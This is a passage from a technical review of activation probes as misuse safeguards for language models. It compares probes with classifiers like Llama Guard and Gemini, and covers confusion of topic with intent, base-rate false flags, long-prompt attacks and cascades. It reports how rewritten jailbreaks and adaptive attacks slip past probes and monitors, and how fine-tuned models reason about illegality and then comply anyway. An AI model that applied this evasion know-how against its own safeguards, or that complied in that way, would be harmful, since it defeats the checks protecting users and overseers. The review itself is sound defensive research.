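*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) provides the broadest favourable evidence, covering 12 small open models. They come from four families, with three versions of each: a base model, an instruction-tuned version, and a version with its weights edited to remove refusals.

Llorente-Saguer built a linear probe from only 100 harmful requests in the AdvBench dataset and 100 ordinary instructions in the Alpaca dataset. The probe's weights began as the difference between the average activations for the two sets. Users compute the same kind of difference to remove a model's refusals. An optimiser then adjusted the weights slightly.

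Across the 12 models, the average AUROC was 0.982, and the probes caught 80% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. The direction also worked on two collections of harmful prompts not used in training. Removing a model's refusals changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003, so the probes were not simply predicting refusals.

Some separate classifiers did better than the probes on the same prompts. At a false positive rate of 1%, WildGuard caught 99.6%, Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2% and ShieldGemma caught only 30.4%. The probes came between them, which is impressive because all three classifiers have at least five times as many weights as any of the 12 models. Latent Guard, a detector that Zhao and colleagues built from their harm signal, caught 57.6%. In their own tests on one model, it had recognised 75% of jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, so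 the ranking of these detectors depends on the attacks in the test.

#### A different reading gives a different direction

Llorente-Saguer also gives a reason not to call any of these directions the model's representation of harm. The main experiments find a direction using the highest value of each number in the activation across all the prompt's tokens. Reading only the last formatting token gives another direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, but it is about 73 degrees from the first, and two unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart. Erasing the last-token direction from the activations hardly affected detection by the first method.

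Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal at the last formatting token, and researchers who remove refusals from models usually find the direction to remove there too. On the four instruction-tuned models, reading at that token caught 91% of harmful prompts, compared with 81% for the other way of reading the activations. A developer who picks the most accurate probe may therefore end up with one that partly tracks refusal. Llorente-Saguer's result on models without refusals doesn't rule this out, because it comes from the other way of reading. The measurements also can't show whether the two directions reflect one feature or two.

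Training can also change the direction. In the Gemma 3 family, the direction found in the base model detected 17.5% of harmful prompts in the instruction-tuned version, while a direction fitted to that version detected 75.1%. The change was much smaller in the other three families.

These results all come from single messages in clean English. The harmful and harmless prompts also mostly differ in topic, so the study separates harm from refusal much better than it separates harm from topic.

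### Predicting what the model will do

Developers sometimes do want to know what the model is about to do. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) studied open models that write a long chain of reasoning before answering. Developers had fine-tuned these models on science and mathematics problems, which weakened their earlier safety training. Given a harmful request, such a model might write in its reasoning that smuggling drugs is illegal and then explain how to do it anyway.

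Chan and colleagues trained a linear probe on a model's activations at the end of its reasoning to predict whether its answer would be safe. They used the F1 score to compare the probe with classifiers that read the reasoning as text. This score combines the share of safe answers found with the share of "safe" predictions that are right. On one model and three sets of harmful prompts, the probe scored between 69 and 74, and the best text method on each set scored between 52 and 65. In a smaller test with 60 examples, the probe also beat GPT-4.1, o4-mini and a group of graduate students. Students who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

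The probe's lead was less clear on two other models. It still had the highest F1 score on both, but one of the text classifiers did better on a measure that covers every threshold, slightly on one model and clearly on the other.

The probe could also make its prediction early. Its F1 score was about 50 before the reasoning began and rose steadily to between 75 and 80 by the end. Chan and colleagues consider it reliable from about halfway, which would leave time to stop the model before it wrote any of the answer.

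Every prompt in these experiments was harmful, and the probe predicted whether the model would comply. The probe therefore couldn't succeed just by recognising a dangerous topic, but the experiments also didn't test whether it could tell an attacker from a defender. Predicting compliance would be a useful addition to a misuse probe, since a harmful request that the model is going to refuse needs no further action.

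### What a probe learns from easy data

One reason to doubt probes is that they can easily learn something irrelevant. Llorente-Saguer noticed that every AdvBench prompt ends with a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt does. Checking for the full stop alone separated the two datasets with an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer deleted the punctuation before training any probes.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that many published probes have this kind of problem. Their probes were at least 98% accurate on prompts from the collections used in training, but on two unfamiliar collections they recognised fewer than half of the harmful prompts, and in some cases none. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar collections, so high accuracy there doesn't show that a probe has learned anything beyond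 vocabulary.

GPT-4o then rewrote harmful prompts to make them harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, the probes classified most of them correctly. The probes had apparently learned the phrasing typical of their harmful examples. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a collection of questions such as "How to kill a Python process" that contain alarming words.

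These results seem to conflict with Llorente-Saguer's, where probes worked well on new collections and on XSTest. The training data may explain much of the difference. In the experiment on unfamiliar collections, Wang and colleagues took their harmless examples from Alpaca, which consists of instructions, and their harmful examples from collections such as ForbiddenQuestions. A probe could do well in training by distinguishing questions from instructions, but it would then classify a harmful instruction as harmless. Llorente-Saguer trained on both harmful and harmless instructions. Wang and colleagues also mainly used the last token of the last layer, which may be a poor place to probe. Their results are therefore more a warning about careless training than proof that probes can't do better.

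### The same topic, a different request

XSTest is weaker than it may seem at showing whether a probe detects intent or only topic. A question about killing a Python process contains a violent word, but its topic is ordinary programming, so a probe that detects only dangerous topics would correctly classify it as harmless. Distinguishing intent from topic requires harmless requests about dangerous subjects.

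Schwarz (2026) used 450 pairs of requests in *The Entanglement Wall*. Language models drafted each pair to cover the same topic in a similar form, but one request asked for something harmful and the other for legitimate work. For example, one might ask for help deploying a piece of malware and the other for help analysing it after an attack. Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair by hand, and treated one set of 70 as the main test.

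The probes follow Llorente-Saguer's method, using 100 requests from AdvBench and 100 from Alpaca, on five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Schwarz set each threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests in a separate AdvBench sample, then applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to the pairs.

| Model | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless partners flagged | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged | AUROC on the pairs |
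|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 98.6% | 0% | 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 1.2% | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.4% | 0% | 0.81 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 100% | 97.1% | 0.4% | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 94.3% | 68.6% | 0% | 0.86 |

All five probes had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on the easier test, which used AdvBench for the harmful prompts and XSTest for the harmless ones. But the Llama probe also flagged 69 of the 70 legitimate requests for help, so a developer who looked only at the AUROC and the XSTest column would wrongly think the probes were ready to use.

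#### Right order, wrong threshold

The probes were not blind to what the user was asking for. Within a pair, the harmful request got the higher score between 83% and 93% of the time. The trouble is that a threshold has to work across pairs. Suppose a probe gives these scores:

| Topic | Attacker's request | Defender's request |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a server | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Phishing emails | 0.60 | 0.40 |

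The attacker scores higher than the defender on both topics. But a threshold of 0.5 also flags the defender who asks about the server, and a threshold of 0.8 misses the attacker who wants phishing emails. No threshold classifies all four requests correctly, because the difference between topics is as large as the difference between attacker and defender.

Similarly, in the real data, most of the harmless partners scored higher than nearly all the XSTest prompts on every model. A new threshold chosen from some of the pairs and tested on the rest still gave an average error of 23% to 33%, counting missed attacks and false flags equally. Guessing would give 50%. Schwarz concludes that such probes detect risk but can't judge context. The data seem to support a slightly different conclusion, that the score depends heavily on the topic and somewhat on the request.

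The activations carried some information beyond vocabulary. Classifiers trained on the same 200 examples to count words or groups of letters also did well on the easy test, but their AUROC on the pairs was only 0.54 to 0.57, close to guessing.

#### How much is the training data to blame?

The training data for the probes in the main test contained no harmless requests about dangerous topics, so training didn't require the probes to distinguish harmful from harmless requests on the same topic. More complex probes trained on the same examples didn't solve the problem. They flagged at most 21% of the harmless counterparts, but only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests.

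Better data helped much more. On three of the models, Schwarz trained probes directly on some of the pairs, and the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the others. They also worked well on two further sets of pairs. Probes can therefore recover the distinction from the activations, but they may not be needed for it. A word-counting classifier trained on the pairs reached 0.955, so the two kinds of request must still differ in wording.

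A more realistic version used a separate collection of about 4,100 labelled requests, sorted by Schwarz into 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. The resulting probes caught 87% to 97% of harmful requests in the main set and flagged 13% to 26% of their harmless partners. On the other sets they flagged fewer harmless requests, 5% to 14%, but in the worst case caught only 56% of the harmful ones. These results are much better than those in the table above, but the probes still flag far too many harmless requests for a system that blocks people without a second check.

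Schwarz also ran a prompted classifier, though only to check the labels. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled each of the 900 requests separately, using the written labelling rules, and its labels matched Schwarz's 94% of the time. The comparison with the probes favours GPT-5.6 Sol, because the rules define exactly the distinction in question, while the probes had to learn it from 200 unsuitable examples. Even so, a large model that reads the text seems much better at this task than a small probe trained on broad data.

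Schwarz's pairs are synthetic, and no second person labelled them. The harmless half of each pair is also much harder to classify than typical traffic, so the results don't imply that a deployed probe would flag most of its users. Developers of production probes know about the problem, and Kramár and colleagues count errors on hard negatives when they choose between probes. Security researchers, biologists and others who work on dangerous subjects every day are most at risk of false flags.

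### Requiring more evidence

He and colleagues tried to fix the problem in training. Their probe, described earlier, requires evidence from several stretches of text, which should prevent a single alarming word from triggering the probe. Their training data for chemical weapons also pairs harmful requests with legitimate questions on related topics.

The gains were largest for biological weapons. The table shows the AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates, as a percentage:

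| Training method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window with softmax-weighted loss | 65.4 | 60.9 | 70.5 |
| Average of the eight highest windows | 78.8 | 77.7 | 82.9 |
| The same, with the penalty on harmless exchanges | 82.2 | 80.5 | 84.6 |

On Llama, the last of these probes did about as well as a version of the model that He and colleagues had fine-tuned as a classifier, which scored 82.4. In one conversation that the old probe flagged and the new one passed, a novelist wanted names for fictional diseases and had suggested "Neo-Ebola".

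Topic still affects the scores a great deal, though. He and colleagues tested the chemical-weapons probe against two samples of harmless conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. The Llama probe scored 87.6 against random conversations on other subjects, but only 68.0 against conversations about chemistry. The harmful examples were the same both times, so the difference comes entirely from the subject of the harmless conversations.

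They also wrote 448 innocent prompts built around dangerous biological terms, such as crossword clues and requests to correct a typing error. Every probe did worse on these than in the main tests, and the new one was only 1.5 to 2.7 points better than the old one on an ordinary AUROC. The fine-tuned classifier got worse by a similar amount, so evidently even a full language model can learn to rely on keywords if they predict the labels in its training data. The new probe also flagged players asking for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a virus. Their conversations discuss infection throughout, so the evidence is consistent across the text even though nobody intends harm.

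### Asking the model to classify

David and Fomin changed the input instead, by adding the classification instruction described earlier. Testing each probe on a dataset it was not trained on avoids the inflated results that Wang and colleagues warn about.

Meaningless labels matched the real ones on AUROC, but at a false positive rate of 1% the real ones did better on two of the three models. The table shows the change in the share of malicious prompts caught, in percentage points:

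| Classes in the instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
| Malicious or benign | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

Results varied widely around these averages. With the second instruction, the share of attacks caught on Llama rose from 24% to 45% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and from 78% to 94% on AdvBench. On Qwen, it fell from 15% to under 1% on a collection of attempts to extract a secret from a model. So even with this instruction, a probe that does very well on AdvBench can miss more than half of the attacks in another collection.

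The experiment shows that probes can generalize better to unfamiliar attacks. It provides little evidence on whether they detect intent or only topic, because the harmless prompts came largely from general chat and instruction datasets, not from people asking legitimate questions about the same subjects. David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself. Running their instruction on Schwarz's pairs would be a useful next test.

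### What the conversation does not contain

Better data may teach a probe to distinguish harmful content from content that is merely on a dangerous topic, but it can't teach a probe to distinguish users' purposes when their requests are identical. In the table at the start of this section, the attacker and the hired tester ask for the same exploit in the same words. The model computes the same activations for both, so a probe must give them the same score. A separate classifier has the same limitation because it receives the same text from both. A model trained to refuse may answer one and not the other, but only because it picks its tokens partly at random.

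This puts a floor under the error rate. If a share q of the people who send a particular text mean harm, then no safeguard that reads only the text can do better on average than

error rate = the smaller of q and 1 − q

Suppose 1,000 people send the same request for the exploit and ten of them are attackers. Allowing the request helps ten attackers, and blocking it turns away 990 people with good reasons. Allowing it gives the lower error rate, 1%, but a developer who considers one successful attack worse than 100 needless refusals would block it. A larger classifier or a better probe can't improve on either choice.

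Schwarz makes the same point by treating the correct decision as a function of the text, the user's intent, and the context, which includes the user's role, the target and whether the user has permission. A safeguard has only the text, plus whatever the user chooses to reveal about intent and context. Sometimes that is enough, as when a user names a victim or asks how to avoid the police. A long conversation may also contain internal documents and server logs that an outsider would find hard to fake. But an attacker can copy a defender's wording and can easily type "I have the owner's permission".

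A developer can avoid part of the problem by making rules about content instead of purpose, as Anthropic does when it blocks exploit development for all users of Fable 5. A probe can enforce such a rule without detecting intent, but the rule also blocks legitimate testers.

Reducing that problem requires information from outside the conversation. Schwarz suggests verifying the user's role, their permission and who owns the target, along with limits on use and human review, but did not test a system that uses these measures. The account's history can also help, since a person who asks for exploits against 50 unrelated companies is probably not working for all of them. None of this evidence is conclusive, because attackers can steal credentials or open new accounts, and an approved user can later misuse the model.

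## Accuracy on real traffic and under attack

The earlier threshold example assumed that about one exchange in 1,000 is harmful. If misuse is rarer, an even larger share of flags is wrong. Suppose 10 exchanges in every million are harmful. A safeguard with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 1,000 harmless exchanges per million, so even if it caught all 10 harmful ones, about 99% of its flags would be wrong.

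The table shows how low the false positive rate has to be before flags mean much, assuming the safeguard catches all 10 harmful exchanges:

| False positive rate | False flags per million exchanges | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

In general, if a share p of exchanges is harmful, and the safeguard catches a share c of them at a false positive rate f, then

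share of flags that are correct = p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)·f)

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on detecting impersonation, considers a case where 0.1% of interactions are attacks. If a defence stops 90% of them and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, 47.4% of its interventions are correct. If only 10 in a million interactions were attacks, less than 1% would be correct. The defence's AUROC would be the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. Developers rarely know the true rate of misuse, so the paper recommends reporting results for a range of rates.

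This problem is hard to see in benchmark scores because a large share of benchmark examples are harmful. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that a small neural-network probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score of 82.7 on BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Aegis-Guard, a separate classifier with 7 billion weights, scored 74.7. The probe caught 81% of harmful examples, and 84% of its flags were correct. If half of the examples were harmful, its false positive rate was about 15%. At that rate, the probe would raise about 150,000 false flags in the illustrative million exchanges while catching eight attacks, and its F1 score would fall from 82.7 to about 0.01.

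*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids F1 scores for this reason and measures how many attacks a monitor catches while flagging less than 10% of harmless conversations. That is a better measure, but a 10% limit is still far too loose for a service with millions of users.

### When the traffic changes

A threshold that gives the desired false positive rate on one set of conversations may give a different rate on another. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of a sample from WildChat. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real chats, the same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6%. Resetting the thresholds to bring the rate back to 1% made the monitors miss more test requests. WildGuard, a separate classifier, missed 177 of 344 at its first threshold and 258 at the new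 one.

The share of attacks a probe catches can also change while its ranking of exchanges stays almost the same. When David and colleagues added typing errors to messages, their probe's AUROC fell by only 0.55 points, but the share of malicious prompts it caught fell by 12 points. The errors pushed malicious prompts below the threshold more often than they pushed harmless ones above it.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found a similar effect in probes for malicious instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads. Training on closely matched harmless examples cut false flags on harmless look-alikes from 98% to 11% in familiar applications. In new applications, the improved probe ranked attacks above their harmless counterparts more reliably than the standard probe. But its scores were lower overall, so at the default threshold it caught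 only 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probe.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold chosen on one dataset did not work on another, and advises developers to reset it using their own data. Developers can do this to limit false flags, but missed attacks are much harder to measure on live traffic.

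### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed their tests around such changes. They trained 13 versions of a probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared them with three prompted classifiers: Gemini 2.5 Flash, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The probes and classifiers all judged only the user's side of the conversation, before the model answered.

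The study used nine test sets, several of which were unlike anything in the training data:

| Test set | Contents | Similar examples in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts | Harmless coding requests | Yes, but from a different Google product |
| Long ordinary prompts | Coding requests with whole codebases attached, over 900,000 tokens on average | No |
| Short hard negatives | Harmless security questions that resemble attacks | Yes |
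| Multi-turn hard negatives | Conversations about security that never become malicious | Yes |
| Short attacks | Attack requests of under 10,000 tokens, labelled by security experts | Yes |
| Long attacks | Attack requests placed before, after or among codebases | No |
| Multi-turn attacks | Conversations that start innocently and become malicious | Yes, but only 41 |
| Old jailbreaks | Existing jailbreak techniques applied to the short attacks | No |
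| New jailbreaks | Short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote for this study | No |

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold using only short attacks and short ordinary prompts unrelated to coding. The tests therefore also show whether a threshold works on different traffic.

#### One number for nine error rates

To rank the methods, the study combines all nine error rates using the weights described earlier. The published totals match this formula:

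weighted error = (50 × O + 5 × M + 2 × H) / 57

For the probe that the researchers selected for further experiments, the average false positive rate on the two ordinary sets (O) is about 0.97%, the average false negative rate on the five attack sets (M) is 16.5%, and the average false positive rate on the two sets of hard negatives (H) is 9.1%. These rates give a weighted error of about 2.6%.

The weights apply to rates, not to numbers of people, so the weight of 50 does not put users' convenience far ahead of security. With 10 attacks in a million exchanges, one percentage point of false flags affects about 10,000 innocent exchanges, while one percentage point of misses means missing a tenth of an attack on average. If the false-flag rate is weighted ten times as heavily as the miss rate, one missed attack counts as much as 10,000 false flags.

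#### Results

The next two tables show the three prompted classifiers and seven of the probes, from lowest to highest weighted error. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keep the best versions. The first table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each method flagged:

| Method | Short ordinary | Long ordinary | Short hard negatives | Multi-turn hard negatives |
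|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 14.1 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.7 | 13.1 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 7.0 | 4.9 |
| Probe found by AlphaEvolve | 0.1 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Selected probe (rolling attention) | 0.7 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.1 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7 | 0.2 | 25.5 | 14.8 |
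| MultiMax probe | 0.3 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1 | 0.5 | 11.4 | 8.2 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 16.8 | 75.4 |

The second gives the percentage of attacks that each method missed, and its weighted error:

| Method | Short | Long | Multi-turn | Old jailbreaks | New jailbreaks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.6 | 2.04 |
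| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 13.4 | 20.8 | 10.6 | 33.9 | 2.21 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
| Probe found by AlphaEvolve | 9.7 | 4.8 | 32.0 | 11.3 | 27.6 | 2.53 |
| Selected probe (rolling attention) | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4 | 55.4 | 27.4 | 10.6 | 41.8 | 3.71 |
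| MultiMax probe | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 5.2 | 44.8 | 5.35 |
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 | 8.63 |

The selected probe performed better than Flash Lite but worse than Flash and Pro. According to the paper's text, another version of the rolling attention probe outperforms all the language models, but the paper's table lists that version's weighted error as 2.50%, which is higher than Flash's and Pro's. Still, a probe that adds almost no computation performed almost as well as a language model that has to process the whole prompt again.

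The selected probe flagged fewer hard negatives than Flash, which is surprising because probes easily confuse topic with intent. The probe's training included hard negatives, whereas Flash had only a fixed set of instructions. But the probe did worst relative to Flash on multi-turn attacks and new jailbreaks, missing about twice as many.

None of these methods is accurate enough to block users by itself. The selected probe wrongly flags 0.7% of short ordinary prompts, which would mean 7,000 false flags in a million such exchanges. Flash would produce about 3,000.

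#### How firm is the ranking?

The error bars are wide, and they overlap for the leading methods. When Kramár and colleagues simulated repeating the whole training and selection process, the selected probe beat the one found by AlphaEvolve only 51% of the time. It beat both linear probes every time, so its advantage over them is much more certain than the ranking of the leading methods.

Some of the test sets are also small. The percentages for multi-turn hard negatives are all multiples of 1/61, so that set probably contains 61 conversations, and the results for Flash and the selected probe differ by five conversations. Of the 812 long ordinary prompts, Flash flagged six and the selected probe flagged ten. Because false flags on ordinary traffic are weighted so heavily, that difference of four prompts accounts for about a third of the gap in weighted error.

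The ranking also depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. An earlier version of the study gave them a weight of 1 instead of 5. With the earlier weights, the selected probe's error is 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The probe benefits because its threshold can be adjusted to suit the weights, while the prompted models give the same yes-or-no answers regardless. But at its new threshold, the probe missed 70% of the new jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues changed the weights because the probes were missing so many attacks.

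How much a missed harmful request should count is a policy decision, and developers revise it. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced changes that would make its biology classifier flag many fewer harmless requests.

### Attacks hidden in long prompts

The Gemini results show that averaging can fail badly on long prompts. The mean probe missed 99% of the long attacks. The attention probe missed 88% of them, but only 10% of the short ones. Text classifiers can also miss many long attacks; Flash Lite missed 55%.

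Training on long prompts solved most of the problem. The attention probe trained this way missed only 1.3% of long attacks, so the design could handle long prompts once it had suitable examples. But this training cost 22 times as much, mainly because of the time needed to move data.

With short prompts, the researchers can load all the training activations into the memory of their AI chips once, then pass over them 1,000 times. They can't do this with prompts of up to a million tokens. At 8 gigabytes per prompt, as in the earlier example, 100 prompts would take up 800 gigabytes. The system therefore has to keep most of the data elsewhere and move it on and off the chips in small batches on every pass. The researchers also had to mix long and short prompts evenly across batches, so that the kind of data stayed consistent throughout each pass. Their custom software made about five times better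 use of the chips. Less efficient training is especially inconvenient for a search like AlphaEvolve's, which trained about 2,500 designs.

The selected probe's short windows avoid this drawback. The probe was trained only on short prompts and missed 3% of the long attacks. The probe found by AlphaEvolve was also trained on short prompts and missed 4.8%, but it benefited indirectly from long prompts because the search used errors on them to select designs.

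The designs that take a maximum over single tokens produced many false flags. MultiMax missed only 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long ordinary prompts, and a larger version flagged 82%. The best design depends on the traffic. The ordinary attention probe did as well as any other design on 12 public classification tasks where the training and test examples were similar.

### Probes and text classifiers on the same attacks

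Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a probe and separate classifiers trained for the same job, using the about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges described earlier. None of these red-teamers had contributed to the classifiers' training data. They set every threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

The probe beat the smaller classifier and almost matched the larger one, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Equal false positive rates on WildChat can hide this difference because few ordinary conversations are about advanced science. A biologist might find the probe much more annoying than the Haiku classifier, even though both refuse the same share of general chat.

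The test may also have favoured the probe, because the attacks were aimed at other safeguards. The researchers cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so the results don't show how the probe would handle prompts as long as those in the Gemini study.

In He and colleagues' tests, whether a probe or a fine-tuned classifier did better depended on the subject. Their Llama probe matched the classifier on biological weapons, as mentioned earlier. On the same version of the AUROC, the probe scored higher on chemical weapons (76.3% to the classifier's 66.4%) and lower on the general high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues' study (66.5% to 74.0%). They suggest that the general conversations were harder for the probe because they were about 300 tokens long instead of 3,000 and had more loosely defined labels.

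*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) also found that the ranking changes with the type of attack. It tested a linear probe on datasets that the probe had not trained on, and compared it with two ready-made text classifiers and a prompted Llama model. The table shows the percentage of attacks each one caught:

| Type of attack | Probe | LlamaGuard | PromptGuard 2 | Prompted Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 69.7 | 97.4 | 36.7 | 85.8 |
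| Jailbreaks | 71.2 | 28.9 | 48.5 | 60.0 |
| Instructions hidden in outside material | 66.7 | 27.4 | 37.3 | 7.1 |

LlamaGuard caught nearly all the plain harmful requests but less than a third of the jailbreaks, while the probe caught about 70% of each. These figures use each method's usual threshold, so the false positive rates may differ. With a stricter threshold, the probe caught 59.5% of jailbreaks and no longer outperformed the prompted model. A high catch rate is not enough by itself, since another text classifier caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. A third text classifier flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught none of the plain harmful requests.

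#### Catching an attack in time

Most of these tests don't measure when a probe raises a flag. A late flag is a particular problem when the model acts as an agent, because an email containing stolen data can't be taken back once it is sent.

Pramod and colleagues count an attack as caught only if the monitor first flags it after the agent has committed to something harmful and no later than the step that completes the attacker's goal. They tested 17 monitor configurations, all of which read text. Some did well on the usual measures, with an AUROC of up to 0.95 on attacks that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps. But all were poor at flagging those attacks at the right time. Probes might help because they can score each token as the agent writes it, but the researchers did not test any.

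### Old jailbreaks and new ones

The old jailbreaks in the Gemini study are existing techniques that change a prompt in a fixed way, such as by adding text to the end. All but one of the 16 methods tested missed more than 1% of these attacks. The exception, a version of MultiMax, missed 0.8% but flagged 44% of long ordinary prompts. The selected probe missed 2.4%, compared with 8.7% for Flash and 10.6% for Pro.

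Results were much worse on the new jailbreaks, and the larger language models now did better than the probe. The selected probe missed 42.5%, compared with 33.9% for Pro and 20.6% for Flash. One likely reason is that many old techniques leave the original request in the prompt, where a probe can detect it, while the new jailbreaks reword the request completely. Rewording can also make a request harmless, so the researchers used a grader to check that the model's answer was at least as harmful as one from a version of Gemini without safety training.

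Kramár and colleagues call the new set "adaptive red teaming", but Gemini wrote each prompt in a single attempt, without feedback from a probe. Real attackers can try again. If five attempts had independent chances of success at the rates above, at least one would get past the selected probe 94% of the time and past Flash 69% of the time. The probe would also flag at least one of the five 99% of the time, which helps the developer. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

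Researchers have also fooled probes deliberately. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts that used adaptive attacks. A probe's good results on existing attacks may therefore not last once attackers adapt.

The other safeguards have the same weakness. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break twelve defences, most of which did not use probes. Participants in the bug bounty for Anthropic's system of two text classifiers found no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic says that the classifiers it uses in production sometimes miss dangerous content and that users can sometimes jailbreak them.

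It is therefore unclear whether a probe alone is easier to defeat than a text classifier or a trained refusal. A fair test would have the same attackers spend the same effort on each defense, with the same model and false positive rate. The studies above don't do this. Anthropic's long red-teaming campaign doesn't settle the question either, because the system it tested had both a probe and a text classifier.

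Such a test would also have to measure what each successful attack achieves. In the Gemini study, a jailbreak counts as a miss whether it gets one widely available fact or a working attack on a power station. In July 2026 Anthropic proposed rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4, based on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. On a scale like this, a safeguard that misses many trivial jailbreaks could be safer than one that misses a single severe one.

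## Combining probes with the other safeguards

None of the probes or prompted classifiers in the Gemini study was accurate enough to block users by itself. Developers therefore combine safeguards, and a probe's value depends on what it adds to those already in place.

Suppose attackers send 1,000 harmful requests. The model refuses 900 of them, and a separate classifier catches 80 of the other 100. A probe can then help with at most 20 requests. If it catches 15 of those, successful attacks fall from 20 to 5. If it misses mostly the same requests as the classifier, it might catch only 2. In both cases the probe could catch about 90% of all 1,000 requests, so its overall catch rate is a poor measure of how much protection it adds. As the title of *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* suggests, most of the requests a probe catches may be ones that would have failed without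 it.

A probe can also be worth adding when it catches no misuse that the other safeguards miss. If it can reliably recognise most harmless exchanges, the developer no longer has to run the compute-intensive classifier on them.

### How a cascade works

In a cascade, a cheap classifier screens everything and passes only some cases to an expensive one. The method became well known in 2001 through a system for finding objects in images, which used a cheap first check to discard most of the picture. Kramár and colleagues use a version with two thresholds on the probe's score:

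| Probe score | Decision |
|---|---|
| At or below the lower threshold | Clear the exchange |
| Between the two thresholds | Escalate it to a language model, which decides |
| At or above the upper threshold | Flag the exchange |

With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, for example, a recipe request that scores 0.02 passes without further review, and a demand for ransomware that scores 0.97 is flagged immediately. A student's question about SQL injection might score 0.4, so the language model reads it and decides whether to flag it.

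If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first escalates a share e of exchanges, then

average cost = c₁ + e · c₂

Anthropic's first cascade used text classifiers for both stages. The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second uses 1 unit of compute, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. The cascade would use 0.33 units even if it escalated nothing.

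With a probe as the first stage, c₁ is close to zero, and escalated exchanges account for nearly all the compute. Escalating 5.5% of traffic uses about 0.055 units, and escalating twice as much uses about 0.11. The developer can therefore escalate many more exchanges than are likely to be harmful and still use little compute.

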